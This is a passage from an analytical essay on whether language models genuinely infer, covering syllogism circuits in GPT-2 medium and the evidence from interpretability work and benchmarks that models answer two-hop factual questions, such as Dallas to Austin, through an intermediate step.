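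The removal experiment doesn't quite show this. If the other heads had mainly worked against the circuit, removing them should have increased the correct answer's lead. Instead, the lead was smaller than the whole model's, so on balance these heads seem to have been helping.

A second experiment gives better evidence that world knowledge matters. Kim and colleagues changed only the subject of the syllogism, for instance from "pilots" to another word, which does not affect which conclusion follows. In syllogisms with words, however, the change reduced the correct answer's lead by an average of 0.66, about three times the original lead, so the model preferred the wrong answer on average.

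The circuit seems to be somewhat sensitive to the particular letters too, even though the average change with letters was 0.00. If we replace one random letter with another, the average should be close to zero even if letters matter, because helpful and harmful changes cancel out. The spread of the changes is more informative, and it was 0.64 for letters, compared with 1.27 for words.

Content affected other small models similarly. Llama-3.2-1B, whose circuit resembled the one in GPT-2 medium, was right on 100% of the syllogisms with letters, 81% of those with true premises and 70% of those with false ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B instead suppresses the repeated term at the end of the text, and it scored 100%, 99% and 90% on the same three types.

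The four accounts lead to different conclusions about GPT-2 medium. On Boghossian's account, the model doesn't infer anything, and more experiments on its attention heads wouldn't change that. Its step is also not a bare inferential transition, because "suppress the repeated term" is not a logical rule. The case for calling it one would be stronger if the model responded differently to "all pets are" and "some pets are" in the second premise.

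On Shea's distinction, the circuit's procedure is largely non-content-specific, but when it processes words it works alongside content-specific processing. Shea thinks human concepts also take part in both kinds of processing. The circuit meets Buckner's lower bound because it handles new terms and responds to where they occur. The accounts don't differ on what the heads do, so researchers who call such a step an inference should say which account they mean.

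### Whether human errors excuse the model

World knowledge affects people's reasoning too. Millière and Buckner report that people are more likely to accept an invalid syllogism if they find its conclusion believable. People also do better at the Wason selection task, a test of conditional reasoning, when its rule is about under-age drinking than when it is about letters and numbers. In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues found the same effects in language models. As with the problem about the stew, such errors don't by themselves show that a system cannot reason.

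But this comparison excuses a model's errors only if the model has the rule and something else interferes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat misinference as a performance error, in which another system, or a lower-level fault such as brain damage, interrupts a process that would otherwise follow the rule. GPT-2 medium scored below 60% on eleven of the fifteen forms with letters, where beliefs about the world can't explain its errors. The limits of the rule it had learned explain them better. Qwen2.5-1.5B is a better candidate for interference, since it made no errors with letters on the form Kim and colleagues tested.

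People can also set their beliefs aside when an argument is simple. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a 2011 study by Handley and colleagues in which people read arguments that used modus ponens. Some had to judge whether the conclusion followed, and others whether it was believable. When the two answers conflicted, as in a valid argument that a feather is heavy, judgements of believability became slower and less accurate, while judgements of logic hardly changed.

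A matching test for a language model would include an explicit instruction to ignore background knowledge and give only what follows from the premises. The models that Kim and colleagues studied only had to continue a sentence, and "all pilots are people" is a reasonable continuation. Some of their apparent content effects may therefore come from a tendency to complete sentences with something true.

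## Two-step factual questions judged by all the tests

The question about Dallas joins two facts through an intermediate result that it doesn't name. Researchers have studied such questions closely enough for us to apply all eight tests to the claim that models answer them in two steps.

### The two-step rule and its rivals

The claimed rule is to find the state that contains the city and then find that state's capital. A model could also arrive at "Austin" in at least three other ways:

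- *Direct association*: training has linked "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", and no state comes into it.
- *Guessing from the relation*: the model ignores "Dallas" and names a capital that often occurs in text.
- *Parallel matching*: "Dallas" makes everything Texan more likely, from Austin to the Alamo, while "capital" makes every state capital more likely. Only Austin gets a boost from both.

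If the model only associated "Dallas" directly with "Austin", replacing its internal representation of Texas with one of California would leave the answer at "Austin". If it were guessing, even changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt would make no difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer does change with the city, but guessing can still inflate a model's score over hundreds of questions if many of them share an answer.

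Parallel matching is the hardest to distinguish from the two-step rule, because "Dallas" might boost Austin through an internal representation of Texas. Replacing that representation would then change the answer, just as the two-step rule predicts. Other questions can distinguish the two procedures, such as which state lies directly north of the one containing Dallas. A model that applies "north of" to Texas will correctly answer Oklahoma, whereas matching gives little reason to prefer Oklahoma to Louisiana, another state bordering Texas.

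### What the 2024 studies found

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Sohee Yang and colleagues tested the two steps separately. One prompt asks for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", so the intermediate result is Stevie Wonder. They found substantial evidence that models recall the intermediate result internally, but only moderate evidence that they then use what they know about it to answer. Larger models did better at the first step but not the second.

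*Hopping Too Late* (Biran and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the second step is weak because it starts after the activations have passed the layers it needs. Suppose a model finds Texas in layer 20, but the weights that lead from a state to its capital are in layers 10 to 18. Copying the activation from layer 20 back into layer 8 could let the model use those weights. According to *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Biran and colleagues copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, and the models then did better on two-step questions.

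A correct answer to such a question can also come from a shortcut. If we ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model may say "the United States" just because her name often occurs near those words. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore dropped every question whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*). On the remaining questions, the best models combined about 80% of the pairs of facts they knew when the intermediate result was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

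Balesni and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out shortcuts by training models such as GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one of the two was real. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. Their small transformers, trained on artificial facts, formed the intermediate result but failed whenever the second fact had never appeared as a second step in training. A real fact has probably appeared in that role somewhere in a large model's training data.

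### Finding Texas in the activations

Lindsey and colleagues looked for a representation of Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a replacement model, in which 30 million artificial units stand in for the neurons of the multi-layer perceptrons. Only a few of these units are active on any one text, and researchers can label a unit by reading the passages that activate it. On the Dallas prompt, one group of active units was related to Texas. Lindsey and colleagues grouped the units by hand, but before running the experiments that tested the groups, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

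Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, without using a replacement model. They found 257 neurons with a notable influence on the answer to the Dallas question and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues found: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The Texas group has two neurons.

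The agreement is encouraging, because the two studies used different models and different units. But Arora and colleagues knew which groups to look for, and 234 of the 257 neurons are in none of them. Some labels also match their neurons only loosely. One "Dallas" neuron has a description that is mainly about Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron has a description about words ending in "un".

So both models pass the second test, which checks only whether the intermediate result is present. The test is easy to pass here because a model may well represent Texas whatever we ask about Dallas. A useful control would be to measure how strongly the model represents Texas when we ask something about Dallas unrelated to its state, such as the name of its football team.

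### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey and colleagues ran their interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku because the replacement model provides only hypotheses about how the original works. They first suppressed one group of units at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the Texas units but had little effect on the "say a capital" units, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened the "say a capital" units but had little effect on the Texas units. When they suppressed the "say a capital" units directly, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. The model therefore seems to work out the state and the kind of answer separately, then combine them.

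Next they suppressed the Texas units and activated the units for California, which they had found with a version of the prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This result is the best single piece of evidence that the answer depends on the state, because a model that relied only on a direct association would have kept saying "Austin".

Some of the other agreement between the interventions and the predicted circuit is weaker evidence. The method holds the changed activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any effects on units before that layer must match the prediction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put the most weight on the model's actual answers.

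We can't tell even from the answers how much the model normally relies on Texas, because the researchers set the Texas units to a negative multiple of their original values rather than to zero. Suppose the Texas state contributes 3 points to the lead of "Austin" over the next capital and a shortcut contributes 2. Setting the Texas units to zero would leave a lead of 2, and the model would still say "Austin". Setting them to minus their original values could turn the 3 into −3, for a lead of −1, and the answer would change. The answer can therefore change even when the shortcut could have produced "Austin" on its own.

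Arora and colleagues' interventions on Llama have the same limitation. For each group, they chose one number between −4 and 4 and multiplied the group's activations by it. Suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Intervening on each of the six groups except "state" changed the model's top answer.

Later studies make it unlikely that Dallas is a special case. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, swapping the intermediate result also redirected many answers in three newer Claude models. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) could redirect answers in a similar way in models that reason about pictures.

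### One neuron and fifty capitals

To pass the fourth test, the internal state representing Texas should lead to Austin from Houston and El Paso as well as from Dallas. The two circuit studies don't establish whether it does. Arora and colleagues steered the Texas neurons only in the question about Dallas. One of their "Dallas" neurons responds to various places in Texas, which may reflect a shared state, but knowing what activates a neuron isn't enough to know how it affects the answer.

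They did test the other ingredient on all 50 of their questions, using the most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23. They scaled its activation to between 0 and 2 times its original value and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. In most of the questions, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

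Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that the model goes from states to their capitals internally. The model answers "Texas", as we would expect if it had lost that second step. But the neuron may only determine what kind of answer the model gives. "Texas" is the right answer to the simpler question of which state contains Dallas, and parallel matching would also produce it if the boost for capitals disappeared.

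A more direct test would measure the carry-over from Dallas to other Texan cities. Editing experiments can't settle the matter, because when an edited fact fails to carry over to two-step questions, the edit itself may be faulty.

### Questions with no memorised answer

The fifth test requires combinations that the model has not seen. Dallas and Austin are a poor choice because they must appear together in many documents. The January 2026 post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* uses questions that nobody is likely to have written down. One question is which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon, element 86.

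This question rules out most of the rival explanations. Tesla and radon have no particular connection, so direct association won't help. Each question template has many possible answers, and always giving the most common one would score below 5%. Matching can work only if the model has found the number 86, because nothing else about Tesla leads to radon. A model might have memorised a pair like this by chance, but that can't account for a high score on the whole set.

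The models had to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-step questions, the scores were 3.9%, 7% and 34%. With four steps, every model was at or near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on the two-step questions, but missing knowledge explains little of its low score, because it recalled 99.7% of the separate facts and got 96.8% of the questions right when it could reason in writing.

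The figure for Gemini is uncertain because Google doesn't let users turn off the model's written reasoning. The post works around this by counting an answer as wrong if any reasoning comes back with it, and its author estimates a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the score. Gemini's failure on four-step questions suggests that it wasn't using hidden reasoning. The author expects models to keep getting better at such questions.

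Opus 4 and Gemini reached these scores with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. Without filler, Opus 4 scored 17% and Gemini 46%. Filler contains no information about the question, but it gives the model more positions at which to process the question. It doesn't add layers, so the gain suggests that models don't fail only because the second step comes too late in the layers. A model may also fail to retrieve a fact it knows, and extra positions may give it more chances to retrieve that fact.

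How well known the facts are also affects scores, at least for some models. On a subset that the author expected to be more familiar, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%. Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%, perhaps because it is unusually accurate on obscure facts about prizewinners or because the examples in the prompt changed.

Everyday questions are not necessarily much easier. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 609 of the 1,029 two-step questions for which it could give both facts separately, or 59%, according to Liu and colleagues' counts. GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, correctly answered 233 of 531 such questions, or 44%. These questions did not rule out shortcuts, so some of the correct answers may have come from associations.

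Some models can't combine facts even when the prompt supplies them and the model doesn't have to recall them. Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-step questions perfectly when the prompt repeated the question along with tables of all the facts. But *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion weights from scratch and asked them about three people's birth years, with each question requiring one link to another person. None reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing.

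### When the answer appears before the steps

For the sixth test, we have to say which part of the network corresponds to which step. In the simplest mapping, earlier layers find the state and later layers find the capital. If that mapping is right, Texas should become readable before Austin.

Liu and colleagues checked this order in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using two-, three- and four-step questions that the models answered correctly. They read the activations with Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a second prompt after short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. The model then continues the prompt by describing whatever the copied activation represents. If it describes Texas, Texas counts as readable at the layer the activation came from.

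In Llama 3 8B, the first intermediate result of a two-step question became readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the last token of the subject ("Dallas" in our example). As expected, the answer became readable later, at layer 10.1, at the last token of the question. But on four-step questions, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate result at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this *layer-order inversion*.

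Many two-step questions are exceptions to the averages. The table gives the share of questions for which the answer became readable at an earlier layer than the first intermediate result, counting only questions where both were readable in Llama 3 8B.

| Steps in the question | Questions compared | Answer readable first |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 258 | 37.2% |
| Three | 185 | 46.0% |
| Four | 116 | 69.8% |

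None of these cases should occur if a model could find each result only after the previous one. Liu and colleagues propose instead that the early layers recall many related facts at once, at several tokens, and that attention in the later layers picks out the answer. This would be more like parallel matching than a chain of steps, and an early trace of the answer could influence the final choice without being the result of the earlier steps.

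The finding is weaker than it looks, partly because readings from early layers are noisy. Patchscopes can produce common names there almost at random, and some will be right by chance. To address this, Liu and colleagues discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the question, and the four-step averages for Llama stayed inverted, with the final answer appearing before the first intermediate result. But the averages for GPT-J were never inverted in this way, with or without the filter.

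The reading method may also do some of the reasoning itself. The copied activation passes through further layers before the model writes anything. If the activation contains traces of "Dallas" and "capital", those layers might compute "Austin" from them. Concluding that the original activation already contained "Austin" would then be the same mistake as crediting a network with a sum that the probe computed.

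A model may not use information that can be read from its activations, so Liu and colleagues tested for use by copying an activation from a run with a scrambled subject into the normal run. In GPT-J, doing this in early layers at the last few tokens of the question reduced the probability of the correct answer more than doing it at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, the effect was much weaker at those last tokens than at the subject. Llama therefore seems to have relied less on the early traces than GPT-J did, even though it had the clearest inversion.

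Suppose a weak association gives "Austin" a lead of 0.5 by layer 5, and a route through Texas adds 4 points in layer 20. Patchscopes might detect Austin before Texas, even though the route through Texas supplied most of the lead. Detecting Texas first wouldn't show that the model uses it, because Texas could also appear first in a model that doesn't. Layer-order inversion is therefore evidence against dividing the network into one part for the first step and another for the second, but it doesn't show that the answer is independent of the intermediate result.

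### How much each route contributes

Lindsey and colleagues' circuit contains both the route through Texas and a shortcut, and they don't report how much each one contributes to the lead "Austin" has over other answers. They also warn that their circuits capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model uses the original model's attention patterns without explaining them, and it fills the remaining gaps with error terms that have no interpretation.

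The work on the neuron circuit in Llama has a similar gap. For the question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues tested what the groups of neurons do but not whether they account for the whole answer. They did measure faithfulness and completeness for circuits that choose between singular and plural verbs, where about 200 neurons were nearly enough to pass. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Yao and colleagues in which models could still answer some questions after losing the first of the facts they needed, so the models must have reached those answers another way.

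We could estimate each route's share by replacing the model's whole representation of Texas with its representation of California, copied unscaled from a real run, while leaving "Dallas" in place. If the scores moved 70% of the way from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the other 30% would come from routes that bypass Texas, assuming the contributions add up. Repeating this for large and small cities would also show whether the direct link depends on how well known the city is. The link should be strong for Dallas and weak for a small town that few documents mention alongside Austin.

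### Whether the two steps amount to an inference

The result of the eighth test depends on which account of inference we use. On Boghossian's account, these experiments provide no evidence either way, because they don't concern responsibility. On Shea's distinction, the result depends on whether the step from a place to its capital works the same way for every place. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California, Claude 3.5 Haiku's second step still worked. They also tried places that are not American states, which sometimes required a stronger push to change the answer. They suggest that such places fit the circuit less naturally. The step is therefore more general than a link from Texas to Austin but less general than a rule for capitals of every kind.

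A model that correctly answers "radon" probably meets Buckner's lower bound. When a model answers "Austin", the route through Texas may also meet it, but the parallel shortcut does not.

### The results side by side

| Test | What researchers found | How strong it is | Which rival survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rule and rivals | The rivals also give "Austin" but differ under interventions and on other questions | Sets up the tests, so not evidence itself | All three |
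| 2. Presence | Texas units in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Texas neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | Strong for presence, weak for use | Association and matching |
| 3. Dependence | California in place of Texas gives "Sacramento", and similar swaps work in newer models | Strong | Matching, and association as a second route |
| 4. One shared state | One "capital" neuron matters in most of 50 questions, but only the Dallas question tested the Texas neurons | Moderate for "capital", weak for Texas | Association for some cities, and matching |
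| 5. New combinations | Gemini 3 Pro gets 60% of questions with unlikely pairings right | Strong, but only about behaviour | Matching by way of the intermediate result |
| 6. Match with the algorithm | The answer is readable first in 37% of 258 two-step cases | Moderate against a strict order, weak about dependence | Matching |
| 7. Whole mechanism | A shortcut runs alongside the two steps, in unknown proportion | Weak | Association as a second route |
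| 8. Inference | The second step accepts other states easily and other places less easily | Depends on the account of inference | Matching, on accounts that require a logical rule |

### A verdict for each kind of question

For familiar facts, such as those about Dallas, the claim that the model reasons in two steps is partly right. Claude 3.5 Haiku has an internal state that represents Texas and affects its answer as the two-step rule predicts, so it implements the first step. How it gets from Texas to Austin is less certain, because matching "Texan" with "capital" would give the same results. The route through Texas is also not the only one, since the model has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that may be strong enough to produce the answer alone.

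For unlikely combinations, such as Tesla and radon, a correct answer almost certainly depends on the intermediate result, because the model has no basis for a shortcut that skips it. But models fail on these questions far more often, and we can't tell from a wrong answer which step failed. Yang and colleagues' figures of 80% for countries and 5% for years suggest that a model may have a working second step for one kind of intermediate result and hardly any for another, so success with states and capitals is weak evidence about how it handles dates.

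The evidence that models use each result to find the next is weakest for chains of three or four facts. In Llama 3 8B, final answers appear early, which suggests that association plays a larger part. Even Gemini 3 Pro was near chance on four-step questions that made shortcuts difficult.

The evidence also has a gap. The circuit studies examined familiar questions, where a shortcut is available, while the January 2026 post ruled out most shortcuts but didn't look inside the models. To fill this gap, researchers could replace a model's internal representation of 86 with that of 84 while the model answers the question about Tesla. If it answered "polonium", which is element 84, the model would be using the number to find the element, and no memorised link between Tesla and radon could explain the result.
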